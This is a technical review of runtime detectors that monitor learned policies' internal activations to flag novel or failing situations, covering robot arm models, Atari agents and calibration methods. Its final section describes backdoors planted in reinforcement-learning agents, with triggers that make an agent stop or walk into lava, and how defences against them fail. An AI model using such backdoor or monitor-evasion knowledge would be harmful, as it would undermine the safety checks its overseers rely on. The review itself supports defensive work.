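# Detecting unsafe novel situations from a policy's internal activations

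## What a policy's internal signals are and how alarms are judged

Many robots, game-playing programs and automatic controllers run on a learned policy, a neural network that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. Engineers fit this network to data from human demonstrations or trial and error, and it tends to work well in situations that resemble the data and less well elsewhere. A runtime detector is a second, usually much smaller program that runs alongside the policy. It computes a warning score at every step and raises an alarm when the score gets too high, so that a safer behaviour can take over. Internal-feature detectors compute the score from numbers inside the policy network, while input-space detectors use only the raw observations.

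Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. These policies succeed on more than 90% of the standard tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated exercises for robot arms. One task is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When the bottle was removed from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual spot and grasped the air. When alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm grasped the soup, and when the instruction was a string of random letters, it moved almost exactly as before. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), when the instruction named a different object in the scene, the robot still carried out the original task in nearly all runs.

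Such a network returns an output whatever input it receives. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) make this point about policies that learn by trial and error, and write that such systems "fail silently" in unfamiliar situations.

### Three places to take a reading

Haider and colleagues studied a simple policy that controls a simulated robot arm, which has to pick up a box and carry it to a marked point. At each time step, the policy's network receives 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the goal, and returns four that move the gripper. The network computes these outputs through a series of layers. In the basic design, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* from the layer before it and computes φ(*Wx* + *b*), where φ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which change with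 the input, while the weights *W* and *b* stay fixed after training.

A hidden state is an internal vector of this kind. In a recurrent network, the term refers more narrowly to the vector *h*ₜ that the network computes from the current observation and the previous vector *h*ₜ₋₁, then carries to the next step as memory. It therefore depends on earlier observations in the run as well as the current one.

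VLAs are larger, and their activations are less tidy. They cut images and text into small pieces called tokens and keep a vector for each token at every layer. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) recorded the activations at every layer of seven VLAs and averaged the token vectors separately for each camera view, the words for the object, and the actions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a single layer. It averaged the token vectors separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joined the three averages into one list of 6,144 numbers per policy step. A common way to turn such a list into one score is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations while the policy stays frozen. The simplest probe is a single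 weighted sum. Podolinsky and colleagues use a small recurrent network with about 0.2% as many parameters as the policy.

A detector can take its readings from three places: the policy's input, its internal signals, and its actions.

A detector that monitors only the policy's input needs no access to the policy itself, so it is easy to add to a finished system. However, it reacts to any change in the camera image, including changes that don't affect what the policy does.

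Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that an unusual embedding should predict failure better than an unusual image, because the policy generates its actions from the embedding, an internal summary of the observation. To measure how unusual an embedding is, they train a small network to imitate a second, randomly initialised network on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the imitation error, which is small for familiar embeddings and large for unfamiliar ones.

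Detectors that use a policy's actions look for inconsistency. Römer and colleagues also sample a batch of action chunks (short sequences of future actions) for the same observation and measure how scattered they are. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares successive plans where they overlap in time, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is often about to fail. This method can be slow. Podolinsky and colleagues measured it at 21 milliseconds per step with ten sampled plans, compared with 0.12 for their own probe and 54 for the policy itself. Agia acknowledges that it can also miss failures, because a policy can place an object in the wrong spot with steady actions. The salad-dressing case looks like a failure of this kind. The trajectory hardly changed when the bottle vanished, so a detector that uses only actions would have had little evidence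 of a problem.

The camera image did change. Whether the activations change in a usable way in such cases has to be tested, and Xu's results suggest some caution. Probes could read how heavy an object typically is from these policies' activations somewhat better than chance. Yet when Xu made objects heavier and signalled the change in words or pictures, most policies commanded the same lift as before. Information can be present in the activations without shaping behaviour. This is partly useful for a detector, because the activations may contain a warning that the actions lack, but it also means that a shift in the activations need not matter.

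### Novelty, failure and harm

Papers on detection often conflate three events. A situation can be novel, meaning unlike the training data. The policy can fail, meaning it does not complete the task. Something unsafe can happen, such as a dropped load or a collision. Haider and colleagues counted these separately. They froze their box-moving policy, changed the simulated world in five ways and ran 100 episodes in each version. They called an episode critical if the box fell to the floor or onto the table from a height of more than 10 centimetres.

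| Setting | Succeeded | Failed | Critical drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 86 | 52 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 18 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 11 | 12 |
| Box moves on its own | 44 | 56 | 68 |

The heavy box is new to the policy in every episode, yet the policy still delivers it in 82 of 100. There were 30 critical drops but only 18 failures, so at least 12 of the successful episodes included a critical drop. With the large box, at least 34 of the 86 failures involved no critical drop, so a monitor meant only to prevent such drops would not have needed to raise an alarm in those episodes.

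Xu's heavier objects are a second case of novelty without failure. Simulated coffee or soup made mugs and bowls 8 to 25 times heavier than in training. The success rate of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 90% to 77%, but most runs still succeeded.

A policy can fail in situations that are not novel, which is easy to overlook because detector papers concentrate on changed conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car. A Chinese sign is novel to a system built for Europe, but training can also leave the network unable to recognise a sign within the range it is meant to cover. The paper counts such gaps as out-of-distribution (OOD) too, in a broad sense of the term. In the narrower sense of "unlike the training data", a sign that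 was in the training data is not novel, so a novelty detector cannot be expected to flag it.

Agia's experiments show that a novelty score can be a poor failure detector. Two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. They succeeded 91% of the time in familiar conditions and 41% of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. One detector used the policy's internal features, comparing its image encoder's output with that from earlier successful runs. It flagged every run with unfamiliar boxes, whether the robots failed or succeeded, and missed three quarters of the failures with familiar ones. Some of the policy's failures had nothing to do with novelty, and much of the novelty was harmless, so the detector both missed failures and raised false alarms. Another detector, based on the consistency of actions, flagged 99% of the failures and 7% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes.

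This is one experiment with one way of comparing embeddings, so it does not rule out internal features in general. Römer and colleagues address the same difficulty by raising an alarm only when the embedding is unusual and the actions are also scattered. Podolinsky and colleagues train their probe on examples of failure, so its score need not track novelty. This requires collecting failures first, which can be expensive or dangerous on a real robot.

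### From score to alarm

Most of these detectors work the same way, whichever signals they read. At each step *t*, the detector computes a score *s*ₜ, with higher values meaning more trouble. The designer fixes a threshold *h*. The alarm goes off at the first step where *s*ₜ reaches *h*, and that step is the detection time. If the score never reaches *h*, the run ends without an alarm.

Detectors often smooth the scores before comparing them with a threshold. Römer and colleagues add up the scores in a short sliding window, reasoning that a policy can survive a brief anomaly but not a long series of them. Agia adds up the scores from the start of the run. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue that accumulating evidence is useful in general because real disturbances persist. A smudge on a camera lens distorts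 every frame in a similar way, and a rule that judges each step by itself ignores the evidence from earlier steps.

The simplest measure of a detector is its detection rate, the share of failed or anomalous cases on which it fires. A detector that always fires has a perfect detection rate, so the false alarm rate, the share of normal cases on which it fires, is needed too. Both rates depend on the threshold, but the most common summary, the AUROC, does not. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance level. Suppose two anomalous runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three normal runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomalous run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

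A detector can have a high AUROC even if its alarms are useless, because AUROC ignores when the score rose. In experiments by Haider and colleagues, all three detectors had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98 when a sphere replaced the box. These detectors used observations or predictions of the next observation, not the policy's activations. With a fixed threshold, two of the three often raised their first alarm only after the sphere had dropped.

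Lead time, the time between the first alarm and the failure or harm, is the measure that matters for safety. It is negative when the alarm comes after the failure or harm, and a positive lead time helps only if the fallback has enough time to act. Haider and colleagues call lead time "buffer time". Podolinsky and colleagues use a related measure, the share of failed runs in which the first alarm comes at or before the failure.

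The moment of failure is obvious when a robot drops a box, but not when it hovers over the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model label videos of the runs. It marked when the mistake first became apparent or, if there was no single mistake, when a human operator would have taken over. For a robot that was merely too slow, they used the end of the run. The same alarms would have different lead times under a different convention, so lead times from different papers are hard to compare.

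How often the policy plans also limits how early an alarm can come. In one of the simulated benchmarks, the policy plans eight actions at a time, and the probe gets a new reading every 0.4 seconds. The most common failure there is going for the wrong object, which becomes apparent after 5.8 seconds on average, so the probe gets about 14 readings before then.

Early detection times can also be misleading. On the unfamiliar boxes, Agia's encoder-based detector raised its alarms after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with almost 15 seconds for the detector based on action consistency, but it was faster because it raised alarms on everything.

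### False alarms per step and per rollout

A false alarm rate can be measured per step or per rollout (one run of the policy from start to finish, also called an episode), and the two figures can differ greatly. Haider and colleagues set their thresholds so that 99% of the steps in normal validation runs counted as normal, which gives a false alarm rate of 1% per step. They describe this as a common choice.

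Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step of a normal 200-step rollout. If the steps were independent, the probability of no false alarms would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the detector would interrupt about 87% of normal rollouts at least once. Reducing that to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900 steps.

However, steps are not independent. Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so their activations tend to be similar too, and a score that is too high at one step will probably still be too high at the next. False alarms therefore cluster. At 1% per step, a 200-step rollout still has two false-alarm steps on average, but they are concentrated in fewer rollouts. If the score changed only every 20 steps, a rollout would have ten independent chances for a false alarm instead of 200, and about 10% of rollouts would have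 at least one. If the score stayed constant for the whole rollout, the share would be 1%. A rate of 1% per step can therefore mean false alarms in anywhere from 1% to 87% of rollouts, depending on how strongly scores are correlated over time.

Correlation also undermines the popular remedy of waiting for several high scores in a row. If steps were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row from a given step would be one in a million. But when scores stay high for 20 steps at a time, the rule removes almost no false alarms, because nearly all of them last long enough to pass it.

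The false alarm rate per rollout usually matters most to an operator, since a single false alarm is enough to stop the robot. But the operator can't judge how far to trust an alarm from this rate alone, because when failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the rate is low.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration sets the threshold from whole rollouts, which avoids the conversion problem. "Split" means that the calibration rollouts are kept separate from the detector's training data.

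Suppose we have 99 successful runs and want a false alarm rate of at most 5% per rollout. We record each run's highest score at any step, sort the 99 maxima, and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run is the same kind of run as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. With *n* runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest maximum, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Correlation between scores within a run makes no difference, because each run contributes a single number.

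For a 5% target, the rule requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and no finite threshold works. In the real-robot tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, so the lowest target they could support was about 7%. Some authors instead use the 95th percentile of the scores they have as the threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that does this, describes its error rate as approximate for that reason.

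A common variant lets the threshold change during the run. For instance, *SAFE* (2025) uses a band that a new successful rollout should stay inside from start to finish with the chosen probability.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so the rate for a particular set of 99 runs can be higher or lower. The arithmetic of ranks implies that the true false alarm rate will be at or below 5% for only about 56% of such sets, and between roughly 2% and 9% for nine sets in ten. This probably explains much of why Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on tasks the detector already knew, conformal thresholds met their false alarm target in only 57% to 71% of experiments. The small test sets also added noise. Ordinary conformal calibration on successful runs doesn't guarantee any detection either, because a threshold so high that no run ever reaches it still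 satisfies the false alarm bound. Podolinsky and colleagues propose a stricter procedure that also sets a minimum for timely detection, and that returns no threshold when the data cannot support both targets.

The guarantee depends on the new run being exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists common ways this assumption fails: worn hardware, drifting sensors, a changed environment, or an operator who works differently. The guarantee no longer holds under such changes, which are the conditions people want a detector for. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested the same conformal method on tasks not used to train the detector or set its threshold, it met its false alarm target in at most 21% of the experiments.

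## Atari game policies and distance in the last hidden layer

Researchers often test novelty detectors on Atari video games, where a policy can meet an unfamiliar screen without causing damage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for such policies that uses only the activations of the last hidden layer. The detector learns from normal play which activations are typical for each action the policy can take, then flags a new screen if its activations are far from those typical of every action. The group's revised version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), names the method MDX.

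### From activations to a distance

The policies are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method of learning by trial and error. For each screen *s*, the last hidden layer outputs 512 numbers, the feature vector *f*(*s*). The output layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each action and converts the sums into probabilities. The policy then samples an action from these probabilities.

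To fit the detector, Zhang and colleagues let the finished policy play and record the feature vector and the chosen action at every step. They compress each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. Then they sort the vectors by action. For each action *a* they compute the mean μₐ and the covariance matrix Σₐ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score of a new screen is

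M(s) = minₐ (f(s) − μₐ)ᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ (f(s) − μₐ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest action's distribution. Some later detectors for robot models apply the same kind of distance to single tokens.

Suppose there are only two features and one action. The mean is (0, 0), and the features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared distance of a point (*x*, *y*) is then *x*²/4 + *y*²/0.25, which gives 9/4 = 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and 2.25/0.25 = 9 for the point (0, 1.5). In straight-line distance, (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away because normal points spread widely in that direction. The point (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), 5% of normal points have a squared distance above 5.99. A threshold of 5.99 would therefore flag only (0, 1.5).

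PCA discards the directions in which normal features vary least, where a small deviation matters most for detection. In the 2021 experiments, accuracy generally rose as the detector kept more components.

### What the chi-squared threshold guarantees

The 5.99 comes from the chi-squared distribution. If an action's features are Gaussian in *k* dimensions, we can rotate and rescale them into *k* independent standard normal variables. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, which follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. The designer picks a false alarm rate α and looks up the value that a share α of normal states should exceed. For 50 features and α = 5%, this is about 67.5. The rule needs no examples of anomalies and no separate calibration runs.

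Zhang and colleagues state that M(s) is chi-squared distributed. Their proof works for the distance to one fixed distribution, but they extend it to the smallest distance over all actions "without loss of generality". This extension is wrong in general. Under the Gaussian assumption, a normal state's distance *d* to the distribution of its own action is chi-squared distributed. M(s) is a minimum that includes *d*, so it is never larger than *d*. The false alarm rate per state, which is the chance that a normal state's M(s) exceeds the threshold, is therefore at most α and can be lower.

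If the two-dimensional example has a second action with the same variances and a mean of (0, 2), the point (0, 1.5) no longer raises an alarm. Its squared distance is still 9 from the first mean, but only 1 from the second. The false alarm rate falls from 5% to about 4%, but the second action also enlarges the region in which a novel state can go undetected.

The bound still depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Zhang and colleagues support with an argument from image classification. If every action's features were Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the probability of each action given the features would have exactly the form that the policy's output layer computes. The converse doesn't hold, because features with many other distributions are compatible with the same output layer. The argument also requires a shared covariance matrix, but the detector fits a separate one for each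 action. The assumption therefore has to be tested against the data.

### Robust estimates

A few extreme values can badly distort a mean and a covariance. For example, the five one-dimensional readings −1, 0, 0, 1 and 20 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 64.4, so a new reading of 10 gets a squared distance of only 36/64.4, or about 0.56. Without the 20, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.5, and the same new reading gets a squared distance of 200.

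The robust variant of the detector uses the minimum covariance determinant. For a chosen number *h*, this method looks for the *h* points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact group of that size. It computes the mean and covariance from those points alone. A smaller *h* protects against more outliers but uses less of the data.

The robust detector is most obviously useful when recordings of "normal" play contain some abnormal states. Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing anomalies into the data before fitting the detector. When 10% of the states in the game FishingDerby carried weak adversarial noise (explained below), the ordinary detector classified 66.3% of test screens correctly and the robust one 99.1%. But in Breakout, with screens from the game Asterix as the anomalies, the robust detector's accuracy fell from 87.9% when fitted on clean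 data to 48.3% when just 1% of the fitting data were Asterix screens. That is slightly worse than guessing.

The method fails at 1% contamination, which is odd because it was designed to resist contamination. It may fail because the detector first groups states by action. If the policy responds to most Asterix screens with an action it rarely uses in Breakout, those screens could form the majority of that action's group, and the most compact subset would then consist mostly of Asterix screens.

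### Random noise, adversarial noise and other games

The main experiments used clean fitting data, six games and three kinds of anomaly. For random noise, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the screen. For adversarial noise, they used the policy's own gradients to find a small change to the pixels that pushes the policy towards its least likely action. The third kind was screens from other Atari games. Half of each test set was normal, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

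The table gives accuracy in percent at α = 5%, first for the ordinary detector and then for the robust one. The noise columns show results at the weaker of two noise levels, and these levels differ between games.

| Game | Random noise | Adversarial noise | Screens from other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 51.6 / 63.2 | 88.3 / 90.8 | Asterix 50.4 / 90.6; SpaceInvaders 50.3 / 89.0 |
| Asterix | 50.3 / 84.9 | 88.3 / 93.8 | Breakout 50.1 / 95.0; SpaceInvaders 49.4 / 46.4 |
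| SpaceInvaders | 50.9 / 72.9 | 94.4 / 95.5 | Breakout 51.1 / 80.5; Asterix 50.5 / 97.4 |
| Enduro | 50.5 / 86.7 | 99.4 / 95.9 | FishingDerby 78.4 / 95.9; Tutankham 56.2 / 95.9 |
| FishingDerby | 50.4 / 90.1 | 99.4 / 99.2 | Enduro 50.0 / 94.5; Tutankham 50.4 / 62.0 |
| Tutankham | 49.9 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 94.7 | Enduro 99.1 / 94.9; FishingDerby 75.5 / 94.7 |

Both detectors did well on adversarial noise, which can be hard for a person to see. This is probably because the noise is designed to change the policy's action, which requires changing the features of the last hidden layer. For this kind of noise, reading the policy's activations has an advantage over reading the pixels. Most of the improvement over plain Euclidean distance came from scaling the features. On weak adversarial noise in SpaceInvaders, Euclidean distance reached 55.7%, and dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised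 this to 91.0%. The full method, which adds correlations and separate distributions for each action, gained only another 3.4 points.

When policies were shown screens from other games, the ordinary detector was at or near chance in eight of the twelve pairings, even though a person would immediately spot an Asterix screen in the middle of Breakout. The robust detector exceeded 80% in ten of the twelve, but it failed on SpaceInvaders screens shown to the Asterix policy.

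It is less clear why the robust version helps so much on clean data. Normal play includes rare, extreme states, which may inflate the ordinary covariance so much that few anomalies look distant. The robust version may also simply raise more alarms. The published accuracies allow a rough check of this. Accuracy *A* is the average of the detection rate *D* and the share of normal screens that pass, 1 − *F*, where *F* is the false alarm rate per screen. Since *D* lies between 0 and 1, *F* must lie between 1 − 2*A* and 2 − 2*A*.

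In FishingDerby, with α set to 10%, the ordinary detector reached 99.8% accuracy on strong adversarial noise, so its false alarm rate was at most about 0.5%, a twentieth of the nominal rate. In Asterix, with α set to 1%, the robust detector reached 46.0% accuracy on SpaceInvaders screens, so it raised false alarms on at least 8% of normal screens, eight times the nominal rate. Taking the minimum over actions can explain the low rate in FishingDerby but not the high rate in Asterix. The robust method estimates spread using the most central points, which makes other normal states look more distant than they are. The features may also not be Gaussian.

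The comparison between the two variants therefore reflects both how well each one ranks screens and how often it flags them. AUROC would measure the ranking alone. The 2024 version adds a variant that sets the threshold by conformal inference and does not assume a Gaussian distribution.

Müller, Illium and colleagues criticise these tests in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They argue that an ordinary image-recognition model could probably tell one game from another, and that an attacker with access to the policy's gradients is unrealistic. They also object that the detector judges each screen by itself and ignores the sequence. These criticisms seem fair. The tests include no mildly novel situations, such as a harder level of the same game, and no disturbances in the dynamics, which may show only over several steps. They also do not measure lead time, because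 they score each screen separately.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether a flagged screen was dangerous. A second set of experiments by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They trained policies in eight parallel copies of a game, corrupted the screens in four, and removed the runs that the detector flagged. They found that high detection accuracy sometimes raised the policy's score only slightly, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much the anomalies matter.

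### Policy entropy and milder novelty

An older, simpler method uses only the policy's output and requires no distances or fitting. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), as the warning score. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. The idea is that training makes the policy decisive in situations it has seen, so indecision should indicate a new one.

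In CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right, each policy trained on four levels. The anomalies were screens from other levels, which are much less novel than screens from a different game. Across the eight policies that learned to collect the coin reliably, distance in the last hidden layer had a median AUROC of 0.63, with a range from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors that used only the screens had medians between 0.65 and 0.69.

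The best result, a median of 0.74, came from the entropy of each policy after its first training update, when it could barely play. This doesn't fit the original idea, because such a policy has had almost no time to become decisive. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network still has general visual features, which further training replaces with features that help it win. Müller and colleagues, several of whom worked on the entropy paper, later criticized its tests, among others, as unrealistic.

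Entropy did even worse in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, where Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested PPO policies on four Atari games. The anomalies were recorded screens from advanced levels that the policies had never reached. Entropy's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53, which is chance level. They point out that entropy can be high because two actions are equally good, and that PPO training often includes a bonus for high entropy, so the score partly reflects a training setting.

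Disagreement among several overlapping sub-networks within one policy worked better, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 on three games and 0.58 on SpaceInvaders. The method requires training the policy differently from the start, and the modified policies scored lower in three of the four games.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these signals can trigger a request for help in time. They trained a PPO policy on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin. The policy ignored it and still ran to the right-hand wall. Whenever the warning score was high enough, a second policy, trained with the coin in random places, took over for that step.

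Across 1,000 test levels, the policy did better when it asked for help based on entropy or similar scores than when it got no help. But it most often asked at the wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than using these scores, because some of the requests came early enough to matter. This counts strongly against using the scores as a safety monitor, since random requests use no information about the situation.

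Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an internal-feature detector, on the layer that MDX uses. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map normal feature vectors close to a single point, then scores a vector by its distance from that point. It did better than entropy but only about as well as random requests, and its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the misplaced coin. *YRC-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert, includes both entropy and Deep SVDD.

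To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more helpers on the levels with moved coins, which a real detector could not do. The helper given the raw screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the policy's last-layer features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the features do not represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, and a probe trained to predict the coin's position would be a more direct test. They did not try Mahalanobis distance either, but no distance computed from these features can recover information that the layer has discarded.

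During training, running to the right always led to the coin, so the policy earned nothing extra by recognising the coin and had little reason to keep information about it. Müller and colleagues had warned of this problem two years earlier, giving the example of a self-driving car that might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road because its only goal is to reach its destination.

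## A backdoored grid-world agent whose activations reveal the trigger

Recognising the coin earned the CoinRun policy no extra reward in training, and a detector that read the policy's features could not find the coin in them. A policy with a backdoor, by contrast, has been trained to respond to a trigger, a rare arrangement in its observations. It acts normally until the trigger appears, and then switches to a hidden, harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. The network must therefore compute whether the trigger is present, and a detector might be able to read this from the activations.

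Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested this idea in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They assume the attacker, such as a malicious employee, controlled the training environment and the rewards. The user has the finished network and a clean copy of the environment, but doesn't know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like, and lacks the resources to retrain the network.

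A trigger is novel only to the user and to any detector that the user fits on clean runs. It is not OOD for the policy, because it appeared many times in training.

### Cleaning the observations in Breakout

In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) distinguish simple triggers from in-distribution triggers. A simple trigger is a pattern the environment could never produce, such as a greyed-out corner of an Atari screen, while an in-distribution trigger is one the unmodified environment can produce. They expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, because most detection methods look for anomalies.

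Vyas and colleagues first tested a defence that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, which changes the policy's input and ignores its activations. The defender applies PCA to observations from clean runs. At each step, the defence replaces the observation *s* with

ŝ = μ + P(s − μ),

where μ is the mean clean observation and P is the projection onto the directions that PCA keeps. Suppose clean observations have two coordinates, with a mean of zero, and vary only in the first. The projection then sets the second coordinate to zero. It removes a trigger that adds (0, 3) completely, and it leaves a trigger that adds (3, 0) untouched.

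In the Atari game Breakout, the obvious trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen. The defence removed it, and the agent's score rose above its level in the clean game. The inconspicuous trigger looked like a missing tile in the wall. It was a 3-by-5-pixel patch, and the agent stopped moving when it appeared, according to the experiments' code, the Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*. The defence didn't improve the score against this trigger, even with more clean samples, and changing the number of directions made little difference. The computation also took several days, longer than training the agent.

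This is probably because the corner of the screen never changes in normal play, while the tiles change constantly as the ball knocks them out. The missing tile may not count as in-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's definition, because Vyas and colleagues write that the game's mechanics would not produce it in practice. But the projection's effect depends only on whether the patch lies in directions in which clean screens vary.

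In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a policy that controls a mobile phone network. For each trigger, they divided the length of the part outside the clean directions by the trigger's total length. In the two-coordinate example, a trigger of (3, 4) has a ratio of 4/5, or 80%. The projection restored all of the lost performance when the ratio was 98.5%, but only 22.1% of it when the ratio was 67.4%. It restored almost nothing at ratios of 45.2% and 36.0%.

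However, other methods that used only the input worked. A small neural network separated clean from triggered inputs with an AUROC of 1.00, but it learned from labelled examples of the trigger, which a real defender would not have. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, needed only clean data. Replacing each input with its reconstruction restored 94% to 100% of performance. The Breakout result is therefore evidence against linear projection, but much weaker evidence against input-space methods in general.

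The projection may also be less reliable on obvious triggers than the first Breakout result suggests. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Breakout policies with standard backdoors. The projection raised the average score under attack from 33 to 221 but cut the score in the clean game from 445 to 212.

### The grid world

For the second experiment, Vyas and colleagues used LavaWorld, a small maze that Ashcraft and Karra had designed. The agent has to reach a green goal square without stepping into lava. It sees up to seven squares ahead and three to each side. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the maze, which also contains an extra row of three lava squares. The positions change between episodes. The trigger is a cross of ordinary lava squares, which forms when the extra row meets the river in the right place.

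One normal and one backdoored agent each trained with PPO for 60 million frames. When the cross was in view, the backdoored agent earned a reward for walking into the lava. Without the cross, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 test episodes, so an ordinary performance test would not have distinguished them.

Next they recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in the backdoored agent's actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. They used a Mann-Whitney test on each neuron to compare 1,000 episodes with the goal in view (3,682 samples) with 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view (3,219 samples). In effect, this tests whether the neuron's AUROC for telling trigger samples from goal samples differs from 0.5.

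Many neurons differed significantly at the 5% level, but this is weak evidence. With samples this large, even an AUROC of 0.514 is significant. About 13 of the 256 neurons would pass by chance even if the trigger had no effect, and passing is easier still because neighbouring steps in an episode are not independent. The size of the differences is more informative. In Vyas and colleagues' plots, some neurons have clearly different distributions in the two conditions, while others pass the test with nearly the same median in both. Activations were generally more spread out when the trigger was in view.

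Another weakness is that the published analysis covers only the backdoored agent. A green square and a cross of lava are different scenes, so a normal agent's activations would probably differ between them too. Running the same test on the normal agent would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

### Nine simple classifiers

The classifiers don't use these comparisons, because a real defender would have no trigger episodes. Vyas and colleagues fitted them on 10,000 clean episodes. For each neuron, they set a lower limit at the 0.5th, 1st or 2nd percentile of its clean activations and an upper limit at the 98th, 99th or 99.5th, giving nine combinations. The detector counts the activations outside their limits and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. They tried every threshold from 1 to 80.

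Limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles leave 4% of normal activations outside, or about ten of 256 neurons at a typical step. The detector therefore flags steps where unusually many activations are mildly extreme. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not account for how the neurons vary together.

With these limits, which gave the best result, the detector flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without. The paper's introduction gives the best AUROC as 0.96, but its results section gives 0.98. Most of the nine classifiers had an AUROC above 0.95, so the exact limits mattered little.

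The 92% is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 720 settings (nine classifiers with 80 thresholds each), and picking the best one requires trigger episodes. A user with only clean episodes could set the false alarm rate but could not check the detection rate.

Triggers are also supposed to be very rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

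### Whether the alarm comes before the lava

Vyas and colleagues present the detector as a runtime defence that could hand control to a human operator. But they score whole episodes and report no detection times, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarm came before the agent stepped into the lava.

If each sample is one step, as the code suggests, the sample counts imply that the trigger was in view for an average of only 3.2 steps per episode, which leaves little time for an alarm. The paper does not make clear whether the detector counts extreme activations at a single step or over the whole episode. A single-step count could raise an alarm as soon as the cross came into view, while a count over the whole episode might reach the threshold too late. In this maze, an alarm one step before the lava would be enough because the agent can stand still, but a car would need more warning.

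The two experiments also don't compare input-space and internal detection directly. The input defence failed in Breakout and the activation detector succeeded in LavaWorld, but neither was tried on the other's task. An input-space detector might also do well in LavaWorld, because the agent's view is a small grid. A program that recorded the lava shapes in clean episodes could flag a cross if none had appeared in them.

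The evidence for the activation detector comes from one small environment and one trigger. Vyas (2025) develops the method further in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but acknowledges that its evaluation was limited to benchmarks such as MiniGrid (the family of mazes that includes LavaWorld) and Atari. The 2024 experiments did not test the harder case of an adversary who knows about the monitor.

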